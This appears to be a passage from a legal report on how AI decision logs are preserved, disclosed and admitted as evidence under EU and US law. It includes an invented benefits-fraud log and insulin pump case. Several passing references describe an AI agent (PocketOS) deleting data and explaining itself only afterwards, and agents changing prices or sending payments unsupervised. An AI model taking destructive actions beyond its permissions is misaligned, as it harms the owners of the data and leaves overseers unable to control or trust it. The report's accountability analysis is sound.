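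After a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights obligations, the provider must normally report to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 if someone has died. Until it has informed them, Article 73 also bars the provider from investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would be a sensible precaution in a case like the Key Largo crash, where just switching on the Autopilot computer could have overwritten the snapshot. But once the provider has informed the authorities, it need not wait for permission. The rule concerns changes made during an investigation, so it does not clearly cover a routine update that replaces the faulty version.

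Article 73 is in a chapter that the amendments did not postpone, so it formally applies already. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027, so an authority probably could not enforce it before then.

The amendments also let the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order companies to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance. This power covers only systems the Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the Office can use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it could not simply pass a log to an injured person. But the company would still have the log, and a court could order the company to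 disclose it.

### What the AI Act leaves out

These duties would have helped in several of the earlier cases, but they leave out much of what a court needs.

| What a court may need | What the AI Act requires | What it does not expressly require |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance that nobody altered the log | Protection of the system against unauthorised outsiders | Tamper-evidence against the provider or operator |
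| What the human reviewer saw | The names of those who verified a biometric match | The contents of the screen, or any record of reviewers in other systems |
| A copy outside the parties' control | Access for authorities on a reasoned request | Deposit of the log, or of its hash, with anyone else |
| The meaning of the entries | Instructions that help the operator to interpret the log | An explanation for the accused or injured person |

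The last row would have mattered at Lepton, where Helen Rose needed a Fujitsu engineer to explain code 118. The AI Act would have entitled the Post Office, but not the subpostmaster, to instructions for interpreting the log.

Such general wording is defensible, because Article 12 has to cover a small firm's hiring software as well as a surgical robot, and rules that named a particular hash method would soon be out of date. But a requirement that later changes be detectable would not depend on any particular technology.

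Afroze suggests that courts should treat missing Article 12 logs as a failure of the chain of custody. This would be useful against a prosecutor who relies on a facial recognition match and cannot produce the log. It would help a patient less when her insurer holds the log, because she is not relying on the system's output and needs the log to prove how the insurer decided.

### The logging standards

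Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Two logging standards are being prepared. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 provides the international technical specification and that the European draft, prEN 18229-1, will connect it to the AI Act. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 was out for comment. The European standard is due to be published on 30 May 2027, only six months before the first logging duties begin.

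Under the draft text of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an organisation must identify its requirements for protecting the log's integrity ("shall"). The draft recommends timestamps on entries ("should") and lists checking the data for tampering as a possibility ("can"). A provider could therefore conform to the draft without building a log that reveals tampering.

Other parts of the draft would help investigators. It lists a user overriding the system as an example of an event, and a claimant would need records of overrides to calculate override rates like those in the insurance cases. The documentation must explain the accuracy of any timestamps, the retention policy and what happens when the log's memory is full. VDE reports that third parties may access the data only if they have permission and can guarantee to store them securely and delete them when no longer needed. These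 conditions are sensible for a commercial partner, but a claimant's expert might still need a court order.

CEN's European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability as being able to reconstruct how the system was working, so that an authority or the provider can check that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The benefits agency's log could pass this test, because the system may have been running the correct version for its proper purpose when it wrongly flagged the claimant. The definition does not cover what the officer saw or decided.

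The same draft is better on retention. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep its logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. For a woman who loses her home, that might take years. The draft can still change, and following it will be voluntary.

### Court-ordered disclosure and the presumption of defect

Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It replaces the 1985 directive and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not for financial loss alone.

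The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But under Article 9, if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the evidence in an easily understandable form. With such an order, the Key Largo plaintiffs might not have needed a hacker. The defendant can ask for the claimant's evidence too.

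If the defendant fails to disclose, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to prove otherwise. The claimant doesn't have to show that the defendant acted in bad faith, so pleading an honest mistake, as Tesla did, would not prevent the presumption. But the presumption applies only if the evidence was at the defendant's disposal, which the Key Largo plaintiffs could not show until they had the upload receipt.

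The directive makes manufacturers liable, along with importers and some others in the supply chain. The benefits claimant could not use it to recover her payments or sue the agency for its officer's decision. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence in fault-based claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so such claims depend on national rules.

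### A missing log in the case of an insulin pump

In another invented case, a company starts selling an insulin pump in 2029 that uses AI to calculate doses. It is a high-risk product, and the logging duty applies to it. On the night of 3 March 2030 the pump gives its user, Marta, a dose that sends her blood sugar dangerously low, and she suffers a lasting brain injury. She says the pump miscalculated, but the manufacturer says she entered a meal she never ate.

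The log should show what Marta entered, what the glucose sensor measured and what dose the pump gave. Her hospital records make her claim plausible, so the court orders disclosure. The burden of proof then depends on what has happened to the log.

| What happened to the log | Who must deal with the question of defect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer discloses it | Marta must prove the defect, using the log | The ordinary rule |
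| The manufacturer has it but does not disclose it | The manufacturer must prove that the pump was not defective | Presumption for failing to disclose |
| The pump could never log its doses, although the AI Act required it | The manufacturer must prove that the pump was not defective | Presumption for breaking a mandatory safety rule |
| The pump logged the dose, but the manufacturer deleted the log after six months, before Marta complained | Marta must prove the defect, unless the court grants her a presumption because of the difficulty of proof | The log is no longer at the manufacturer's disposal |

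The third row relies on the directive's preamble, which gives a product that lacks legally required logging as an example of a broken safety rule. If the pump had reached the market in 2027, before the AI Act's logging duty applied to it, Marta would have needed another law requiring the log.

In the last row, Marta must show that proof is excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons and that a defect is at least likely. National rules on destroyed evidence may also help her. But a manufacturer that deletes its logs on time could still be in a better position than one that keeps them and fails to produce them. That is a bad incentive, though a limited one, because the deleted log might have helped the manufacturer by showing that Marta had entered the meal.

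Marta must also show that the defect caused her injury. If she proves that the pump overdosed its users, the court must presume causation, because low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin. It is less clear whether this applies if the court has only presumed a defect, since it does not know which defect to compare with the injury. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, for example by showing from the insulin left in the pump that it had delivered a normal dose.

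### How long to keep the log

Marta has three years to sue, counted from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The manufacturer may be able to delete the log after six months, so the log could be missing for two and a half years in which she can still sue. Under the directive, claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear.

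The manufacturer can't simply keep everything for 25 years. The AI Act leaves EU data protection law intact, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose and keep them no longer than that purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, but it can refuse if it needs the data for a legal obligation or a legal claim. It is less clear whether an organisation may keep millions of entries because a few of the people in them might sue.

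There are good reasons to keep logs only briefly. Logs of medical doses, benefit decisions or face searches can expose people if someone steals them, and investigators may later use them for purposes nobody foresaw. In Turkey, stored connection records helped put people in prison because a music or prayer app had contacted the ByLock server. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies store everyone's traffic data for six months to two years. Decision logs are narrower, since each concerns a system that has already acted on someone, but six months of everybody's records is still a lot of data.

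Short retention, however, favours whoever learns of the error first, usually the operator or manufacturer. Subpostmasters took years to learn that others shared their problems with Horizon, and the UnitedHealth plaintiffs needed records from before 2019 to compare its practices over time. A person who finds out after seven months that software influenced a decision may find that the log no longer exists.

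The logs also contain data about employees. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a request by a customer of a Finnish bank, who also worked there, to know which colleagues had looked at his data. It held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but to the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights and the employees' own rights were taken into account. A benefits claimant might therefore learn the time and reason for each access to her file but have to show why she needs the officer's name.

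An operator need not keep every entry for the same length of time. It could delete routine approvals after six months but keep refusals, overrides and reported errors until the time limit for a claim has passed. It could also erase an entry's text and keep its hash, so that the rest of the chain can still be checked, although the hash may count as personal data if someone could work out whom it concerns. The operator should stop deleting entries as soon as it receives a complaint.

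Article 18 of the GDPR already lets people who need their personal data for a legal claim require an organisation to keep the data after it has finished with them, and to limit what else it does with them. Marta could use this right within days of leaving hospital, if somebody told her that the pump kept a log. Otherwise she would have to rely on a court ordering the log to be kept before it was deleted. A court made a similar order in 2025, requiring OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted.

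## United States: preservation orders, rules of evidence and the Justice Department's questions

The 2025 order came in a copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023. Other news publishers have since joined. The publishers allege that the companies trained AI models on millions of articles without permission, and that ChatGPT competes with them as a source of news. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs, the stored record of users' conversations, to find out how often it reproduced their work.

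### The order to keep deleted conversations

OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days if the user deletes it or has chosen a "temporary chat". On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete and to store them separately. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

The publishers argued that someone who had used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be more likely to delete the conversation. OpenAI called this speculation. It objected that the order made it break its promises to hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, though its policy had always made an exception for data it had a legal duty to keep. Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the case, upheld the order in June.

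The privacy objection was still serious. When one user compared the order to mass surveillance, Wang replied that it told a private company to keep data for a lawsuit and did not give the data to anyone. That is true, but a person who deletes a conversation about an illness usually wants it gone, because a thief or another litigant could obtain whatever the company still has.

OpenAI and the publishers later agreed to end the preservation duty from 26 September 2025, and Wang approved this in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had flagged.

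### Twenty million conversations and 24 copies

The next dispute was over how many conversations the publishers could read. The Times had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million with names and other identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99 per cent of the sample was irrelevant. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. She held that conversations containing none of the publishers' work could also matter, because OpenAI's defence depended partly on how people use ChatGPT. Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

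OpenAI has since relied on those other conversations. In a brief filed on 23 October 2026, it reported that its expert had found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one conversation in 830,000, a rate that can't be calculated from the relevant conversations alone. OpenAI added that the publishers' experts had found similarly low rates.

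At one in 830,000, 20 billion conversations would still contain about 24,000 copies. The sample also excludes deleted conversations. If users had deleted one conversation for every ten they kept, and copying was ten times as common in the deleted ones, the deleted conversations would contain as many copies as the kept ones. The logs that OpenAI saved between May and September 2025 include deleted conversations, so an expert with access to those logs could test whether the two groups differ.

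On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse the company of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their work. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the publishers rely on an employee's recent testimony, which they say contradicts the company's earlier statements. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the reporters.

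The court had apparently not ruled on that request by early December. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the publishers were also still waiting for a ruling on whether they could win part of the case without a trial. O'Brien and Noveck put the Times's spending on lawsuits against AI companies at more than $28 million. Few people harmed by a single automated decision could afford a dispute over logs on a similar scale.

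### The duty to preserve and the penalties for losing a log

Under US law, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it is in litigation or can reasonably expect it. Companies usually respond with a "litigation hold", an instruction to staff to stop deleting certain records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which dates in its present form from 2015, governs what happens if electronic evidence disappears anyway. The judge works through these questions:

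1. Did the party have a duty to preserve the information when it was lost?
2. Did the loss happen because the party failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Can the other side restore the information or get it from somewhere else? If so, the rule provides no penalty.
4. Did the loss damage the other side's case? If it did, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the damage.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then may the judge presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the party.

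If the invented benefits agency were in the United States and its log erased every entry after 30 days, the entry for 12 May would disappear on 11 June. If the claimant's lawyer wrote on 1 June threatening to sue, the agency would have ten days to switch off the deletion. If it forgot, but the software supplier had a copy, the claimant would get the copy and the agency would face no penalty under the rule. Without a copy, the judge could let the claimant tell the jury about the missing entry, or bar the agency from arguing that the entry would have shown a careful review. The jury could presume that the entry was unfavourable to the agency only if somebody had let the deletion run to keep the entry from the claimant.

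Before 2015, some federal courts, including those in New York, could order that presumption for negligence alone. The rule's drafters thought this encouraged companies to keep far too much data out of fear. The fear was reasonable, but intent is hard to prove, particularly when the person who knows why a deletion continued works for the opposing party. Judge Bloom found Tesla negligent, but that would not have justified the presumption even if the snapshot had been permanently lost. By contrast, the presumption in the EU's product liability rules requires no bad faith, but it covers only evidence that the defendant still has.

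Ray (2026), in *NY Times and Other Publishers Accuse OpenAI of Obstructing Evidence, Seek Sanctions*, reports that the publishers accuse OpenAI of acting in "bad faith". That accusation matters for the deleted logs because of Rule 37's intent requirement. The tools OpenAI allegedly concealed still exist, so that complaint fits better under other parts of Rule 37, which punish disobeying court orders and failing to disclose.

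Rule 37(e) applies only to information that once existed. If the agency's system never recorded which warnings appeared on the officer's screen, the judge cannot penalise the agency under the rule for losing that information. An operator that records little is therefore safer under this rule than one that records a lot and mishandles it.

### Getting a log into evidence

A party that has the log must still persuade the judge to admit it. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party need only produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what the party claims. For computer records, Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to do this by describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. An English criminal court, by contrast, would presume that the computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary.

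Until 2017, authenticating electronic evidence usually meant calling a witness. Two additions to Rule 902 now let a qualified person sign a certificate instead. Under Rule 902(13), the certificate covers a record that an electronic system generated, and explains why the system produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), it covers data copied from a device or file, and the person signing usually compares hashes to show that the copy is exact. In the benefits case, Priya Nair, the database administrator, could certify how the log works, and Tom Hale, the investigator, could certify that the hash of the copy matches.

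The party must give the other side reasonable written notice and let it inspect the record and the certificate. This gives an opponent time to find an expert, which matters because an honest certificate can accompany a misleading record, as it would have at Lepton. Hale's certificate would not cover the period before he made the first hash.

A certificate establishes only that a log is authentic. The other side can still argue that the log is unreliable or that an entry is hearsay, which is a statement a person made outside the trial that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the event, and the organisation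 must have made such records as a regular practice in the course of its work. The judge can still exclude a record if the opponent shows that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy.

In the benefits case, the same document could be hearsay for one purpose and not for another:

| Item | Who offers it, and to prove what | Is it hearsay? |
|---|---|---|
| The system's flag at 14:07 | Either side, to prove that the system raised a flag | No, because no person made the statement |
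| The officer's typed note, "tenancy history checked" | The agency, to prove that the officer checked | Yes, so the agency needs the business records rule or the similar one for public records |
| The same note | The claimant, to use against the agency | No, because it is the opposing party's own statement |
| The supplier's warning email of 4 May | The claimant, to prove that the manager had a warning | No, because it matters that the warning arrived, whether or not it was right |
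| The same email | The claimant, to prove that the system was faulty | Yes, unless another exception applies |

### Why machine output is usually not hearsay

Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally re-entering the United States said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors offered a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates an agent had read from a GPS device. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the marker was not hearsay, because the program had placed it automatically. It would have been hearsay if a person had placed it by hand and labelled it. The court held that concerns about malfunction or tampering fall under the rules on authentication.

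The reasoning makes sense for a GPS device, since cross-examining a device is pointless and its accuracy can be tested. It works less well when a program makes a judgement, because the hearsay rule still does not apply and the evidence has to meet only the low standard of Rule 901. The law professor Andrea Roth argued in 2017 that courts should have other ways to test such evidence, including access to the software and its earlier outputs. The hearsay rule would not keep out the PocketOS agent's confession, because no person wrote it. If a human employee had written the confession, a lawyer could question them.

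Many log entries also mix what the computer recorded automatically with what a person typed. "Reviewed by J. Smith, 14:09" could mean that the computer recorded Smith clicking a button, or that Smith typed a claim to have reviewed the file. If the log distinguishes these cases, the parties will not have to argue in court about which one occurred.

### An AI summary of a log

A language model's summary of a long log is harder to classify. The model is not a person, so its wording is not hearsay, but the summary may repeat hearsay from the log, such as the officer's note, and each such statement needs its own exception. The summary may also obscure who made a statement. For example, "The officer checked the tenancy history" could come from the officer's note or from a record of the pages the officer opened.

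Showing that the process is accurate is also harder. A program that converts coordinates into a marker gives the same result every time, whereas a language model may summarise the same log differently each time, leaving out different lines. A model may also repeat a false entry as fact, as one did in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. A general test of how well it summarises documents would not reveal that.

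Rule 1006 already allows summaries of records that are too long to examine conveniently in court, provided the other side can examine or copy the originals. A party could use an AI summary to find the important entries, put those entries into evidence, and call a witness who has checked them. This costs more than submitting the summary, but the opponent can then question the witness about why each entry was chosen. Similarly, the Lebanon tribunal refused to admit the prosecution's call tables until a witness had explained how analysts made them.

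### Proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence

Under Rule 702, a party offering an expert witness in federal court has to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A party could try to avoid these requirements by offering a program's conclusion without an expert.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes for the federal courts, proposed Rule 707 to close that gap. The rule would cover machine-generated evidence that is offered without an expert and would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it as testimony. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The proposal exempts the output of "simple scientific instruments".

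Supporters argue that a conclusion should not face an easier test just because software reached it. The Justice Department's representative cast the only vote against publishing the draft, and the department considered existing rules adequate. Other critics feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI conclusions with no expert for the other side to question, and that judges would disagree about which instruments were simple. The first fear seems stronger, because it is hard to see how a party could prove a complex model reliable without calling someone who understands it.

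Whether Rule 707 applies to a decision log depends largely on why the log is offered. If the benefits agency offered the system's 62 per cent score to prove that the woman had committed fraud, it would have to show that the model had enough suitable data and worked reliably on a claim like hers, at an address with a recent change of tenant. If she offered the same score to prove what output the officer had received, she would not be asking the jury to believe the score, and Rule 707 would not apply. Most uses of a log to assign responsibility serve this second purpose.

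The committee published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force. A federal rule also needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it, so Rule 707 could not have taken effect before December 2027.

### Draft Rule 901(c) on fabricated evidence

The committee has been working separately on AI-fabricated evidence. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a working draft of 15 September 2026 by Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic. According to the draft's explanatory note, testimony from a witness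 who was there will not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake can fool such a person.

Capra's proposed list of facts that could support the first step includes odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the chain of custody that made tampering possible, and the absence of the original file when a party offers only a version derived from it. A claimant who received a PDF of an agency's log could therefore point to the missing original. But she would need the agency's files to find most of the other signs, so the rule would protect people better if judges granted early access to the originals.

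The draft also treats similar forgeries differently. If the agency's administrator used a language model to write a false entry, the agency would have to meet the higher standard once the claimant had shown enough evidence of the forgery. If the administrator typed the same entry by hand, Rule 901's ordinary, lower standard would apply. The drafters are mainly worried about photographs, recordings and videos, which AI has made easy to fake convincingly, but log text was always easy to forge.

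There is little evidence that courts need the rule. Brinsa cites a survey of federal judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, in which 15 of 931 respondents (1.6 per cent) had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Most of the 15 had seen it once. Supporters can reply that judges cannot report fakes that nobody noticed. In one Texas case, a grand jury indicted a person partly because an informant had supplied fabricated recordings, although nobody has established that AI made them.

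In May 2026 the committee postponed its decision until the autumn. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said a year's delay was reasonable to get the rule right. When the committee met in Boston on 15 October, an OpenAI lawyer on its panel did not expect there to be a scientific method for detecting AI images. The committee had not approved the draft when Brinsa wrote five days later, so the draft remains much further from becoming law than a rule that has been through public comment. Meanwhile judges can use Rule 901 and their general power to exclude evidence that is more prejudicial or misleading than useful.

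### The Justice Department's memorandum of 3 December 2026

Rules of evidence do not tell a company what to record. On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche gave federal prosecutors a nine-page memorandum with questions to ask about a company's records when they investigate it. According to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, prosecutors should check whether the records "permit a reliable account" of what the AI system did, what people told it to do, what those people decided and did themselves, and which warnings they had.

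The memorandum calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use that name in official communications. The name is misleading because the memorandum uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set. An insurer's claims software or the benefits agency's fraud detector could qualify.

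Blanche issued the guidance with the department's Super Intelligence Task Force, which Bonk (2026) reported on in early November in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. The guidance builds on older guidance. In September 2024 the department told prosecutors to ask whether a company had assessed the risks of its technology, including "false approvals and documentation generated by AI", according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks*. An approval log that software can fill in by itself clearly carries this risk.

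*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memorandum's statement that it "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. Having poor AI logs is therefore not an offence in itself. But prosecutors consider the quality of a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it and what settlement to offer, so a company that cannot explain what its AI system did may get worse terms.

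Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a convicted company's culpability score starts at 5 and falls by 3 if the company had an effective compliance programme. With no other adjustments, this cuts the multiplier on the base fine from 1–2 to 0.4–0.8, so the range for a base fine of $10 million falls from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. The memorandum does not change these figures, and a company can lose the reduction for other reasons, such as a senior manager's part in the crime. But records of what an AI system did could help a company show that its programme worked.

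The department is careful about what it infers from bad records. Robinson explains that using AI changes none of the elements of an offence, and that unexpected behaviour by a system does not by itself make anyone a criminal. Deficient controls alone do not prove the required mental state, with narrow exceptions such as the Bank Secrecy Act. Prosecutors may also credit a compliance programme that gave AI risks proper attention even if it failed to prevent the misconduct.

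If a manager knew that an AI agent was sending false invoices and left it running, a logged warning could help to prove that knowledge. If the manager avoided reading the alerts so as not to know, the log could support wilful blindness, which is enough for some offences. If the alerts went to an address that nobody had been told to check, the log would help the manager but embarrass the company. A company might prefer not to record warnings, but the risk of losing credit with prosecutors gives it a reason to record them.

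### Zero data retention

Blanche's memorandum identifies zero data retention as a choice that prosecutors should examine. Robinson describes this as an arrangement in which an AI model provider does not store a customer's prompts and the model's outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by provider and service. Prosecutors are to ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of the AI use, and whether the company kept other evidence.

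Companies choose zero data retention agreements because data that a provider never stores cannot leak from its servers or end up in somebody else's lawsuit. OpenAI told business customers with these agreements that the 2025 preservation order did not affect them. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters about patients has reason to want such an agreement, and it may also have legal duties of confidentiality. Robinson points out that nobody yet knows how prosecutors will treat a retention choice that a company made to comply with privacy law.

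The arrangement covers only the provider's copy. The hospital can store each prompt and draft on its own servers, under its own access controls, and produce them if a patient is harmed. Prosecutors have much more reason to suspect a company that lets an agent change prices or send payments, chooses zero retention, and keeps no log of its own, because nobody can establish what the agent received or did.

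With zero retention, even a company with a good log cannot have it checked against a copy held by the provider, and investigators must rely more heavily on the company's records. Such a company should take more care to make its log tamper-evident and to deposit the hashes with an outsider.

### Rebuilding an agent's actions across third parties

The memorandum's illustrative questions also ask whether independent personnel can rebuild what an agent did across different systems and third parties, and whether the company can preserve the evidence once an investigation begins. Robinson imagines an agent that changes the price in a supply contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight, with no employee involved. Adding an instruction beforehand and an alert afterwards gives an investigator five events to connect:

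| Event | Where the record may be | What its loss would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A manager tells the agent to cut costs | The company's messaging system | Whether the agent went beyond its instructions |
| The agent chooses a new price | The agent's log, and the model provider unless it keeps nothing | What information the agent relied on |
| The agent emails the supplier | The mail servers of both companies | What the supplier agreed to |
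| The agent books the order | Accounting software, which an outside vendor may run | Whether the order matches the agreement |
| The software sends an alert | A monitoring service and an employee's phone | Who had a warning, and when |

Even if each of these records is accurate, they may be difficult to connect. The accounting vendor may log only a shared password, as Railway did with PocketOS's token, and the mail server's clock may differ from the agent's. If every system recorded the same job number, an investigator could follow the order from one system to the next without guessing from the times. The company has to arrange this when it signs the contracts, along with how long each supplier keeps its logs. Prosecutors can subpoena a supplier's records later, but the supplier may have deleted them by then.

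Having independent people reconstruct a decision from its records is a good test of those records. The engineers who built an agent may know that a blank field means "approved automatically", while an outsider would read it as a missing approval. A company could run this test before anything goes wrong by asking an auditor to explain one of last month's orders from the records alone.

Once an investigation begins, ordinary criminal law is much stricter than the memorandum. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. The statute covers an administrator who rewrites an agent's log for that purpose, but not a company that never set one up.

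The task force may revise the guidance, which Smalley notes came as the Trump administration faced criticism from the public and some Republicans over its hands-off approach to regulating AI. The Department of Justice (2026) presented it as a way to make prosecutors' assessments predictable and to encourage companies to adopt AI safely. It gives no rights to the people an AI system harms. A patient suing over a denied claim would still have to request the insurer's records through discovery, and the guidance would help the patient only if it had led the insurer to keep them.

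## A model record for one AI-assisted decision

In its memorandum, the Justice Department asks whether independent people could reconstruct what an AI system did, but it doesn't list the fields they would need. The benefits case is simple enough to build that list from. Suppose the agency had designed its decision log before 12 May 2026, expecting someone to dispute a stopped payment.

### What the system received and produced

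An investigator first has to know which software raised the flag. The log should give the system's exact version, its settings and any instructions the agency wrote for it. A version number alone is weak evidence if developers can change the software without recording it, as they could with the Post Office's Credence system. A hash of the model file identifies the version much more reliably. The settings include the threshold, which determines whether a score of 62 per cent raises a flag. An agency that rents a model may not have access to the file, and can then log only the version name the provider reports.

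The record includes the inputs exactly as the system received them, to show what information it was working from. A link to the claimant's file is not enough, because staff may have corrected the file since the decision. The snapshot from the Key Largo crash was valuable because it preserved what the car had detected at the time. In the benefits case, the stored inputs would show that the system had attributed a previous tenant's undeclared income to the claimant.

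The log should record the system's output and score separately from what the officer's screen displayed, including any warnings. Only the display record establishes what the officer was shown. At Lepton, the logs proved that Horizon had produced a receipt after its recovery, but not what was printed on it. A screenshot would capture the display but takes up space. Storing the displayed text, the version of the page layout and the part of the page in view is nearly as good.

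### What the officer did and the agency knew

Another group of fields records who acted and with what authority. The ByLock cases showed that a user number may not reliably identify a person, so the log needs the account, the device and the sign-in method. It also needs the officer's role and a copy of the permission in force that day. If the log only links to the current permissions, a later change could make it look as if the officer broke a rule that did not exist in May.

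The documents the officer opened and the time of each action help show whether anyone reviewed the flag, the same question Cigna's patients are still arguing over. The officer should also type a one-sentence reason specific to this claim, which is more useful than a choice from a menu. The officer should do this before stopping the payment, when nobody knows how the case will turn out. The PocketOS agent produced its explanation only after the deletion, and people also explain their actions differently once they know there has been a disaster.

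The agency needs a register of known faults to establish who had a warning, and when. Fujitsu kept such a log for Horizon, but subpostmasters on trial did not know it existed. Each entry should describe the fault, name the versions affected, and list everyone who was sent notice of it, with the times each notice was delivered and opened. The decision record can then link to the register through the system's version.

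The link can also be followed in the other direction, from a fault to the decisions it affected. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented trading agent that stores a false news headline as a belief and buys shares because of it two days later, and again two days after that. A reviewer has to trace the headline forward to both purchases, but none of the designs surveyed in the paper records which later decisions relied on which belief. The benefits agency has an easier task, because it could search its log for every flag that the faulty version raised at an address with a recent change of tenant, and so find other people who had lost payments by mistake.

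### What happens to the record afterwards

The log should record every use of privileged access, to show who could have changed an entry. Fujitsu had no such records for the years before 2009. The agency should keep these access records on a separate system that its database administrators cannot edit.

Corrections should appear as new entries, with the old ones left in place, so that a court can see what the record contained on any given date. After the Turkish authorities removed people from the ByLock list, it still mattered whether they had been on it when a court convicted them.

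Recording the clock source lets readers tell whether two records describe the same moment. Anyone comparing Credence with Fujitsu's raw logs had to know that their times differed by an hour. The log should name the time zone, the time service that sets the clock, and the latest measured error.

A dispute field records when the affected person objected and the words they used. Horizon had no such field. In the agency's system, a dispute should also stop the automatic deletion of the entries it concerns.

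Finally, the log should record each export, with the person who made it, the search they used, the number of lines and the file's hash. With the logged search, an opponent's expert can repeat the extraction and check whether their side received everything relevant. In the Hariri case, defence lawyers found that calls were missing from the prosecution's table.

### The finished record

The entries for the claimant's case might look like this, with times in British Summer Time. The last column gives the source of each entry, because entries a person typed need different checks from entries a server wrote.

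| Time | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 11:30 | Head of service approves version 4.2 with a flag threshold of 50%, and allows one officer to stop a payment alone | Head of service |
| 4 May, 09:12 | Supplier reports fault F-31, wrong flags at addresses with a recent change of tenant. Service manager opens the notice at 09:40 | Mail server |
| 11 May, 16:20 | Service manager forwards F-31 to the officers | Mail server |
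| 12 May, 14:00:00 | Clock is 0.02 seconds fast against the national time service | Log server |
| 14:07:10 | Version 4.2, model hash 71bd…, reads the claim and the address history, including income of a previous tenant | Fraud system |
| 14:07:11 | Score 62%, flag raised | Fraud system |
| 14:07:31 | Account HB-117 opens the claim after a card and PIN sign-in. In view: "High fraud risk". Further down, out of view: "Tenancy changed 2 May, check identity". Score not shown | Case system |
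| 14:08:02 | HB-117 opens the payment history | Case system |
| 14:09:05 | Reason: "Undeclared income at this address" | Officer |
| 14:09:12 | HB-117 stops the payment | Case system |
| 15:00:00 | Latest hash deposited with an outside time-stamp authority | Authority |
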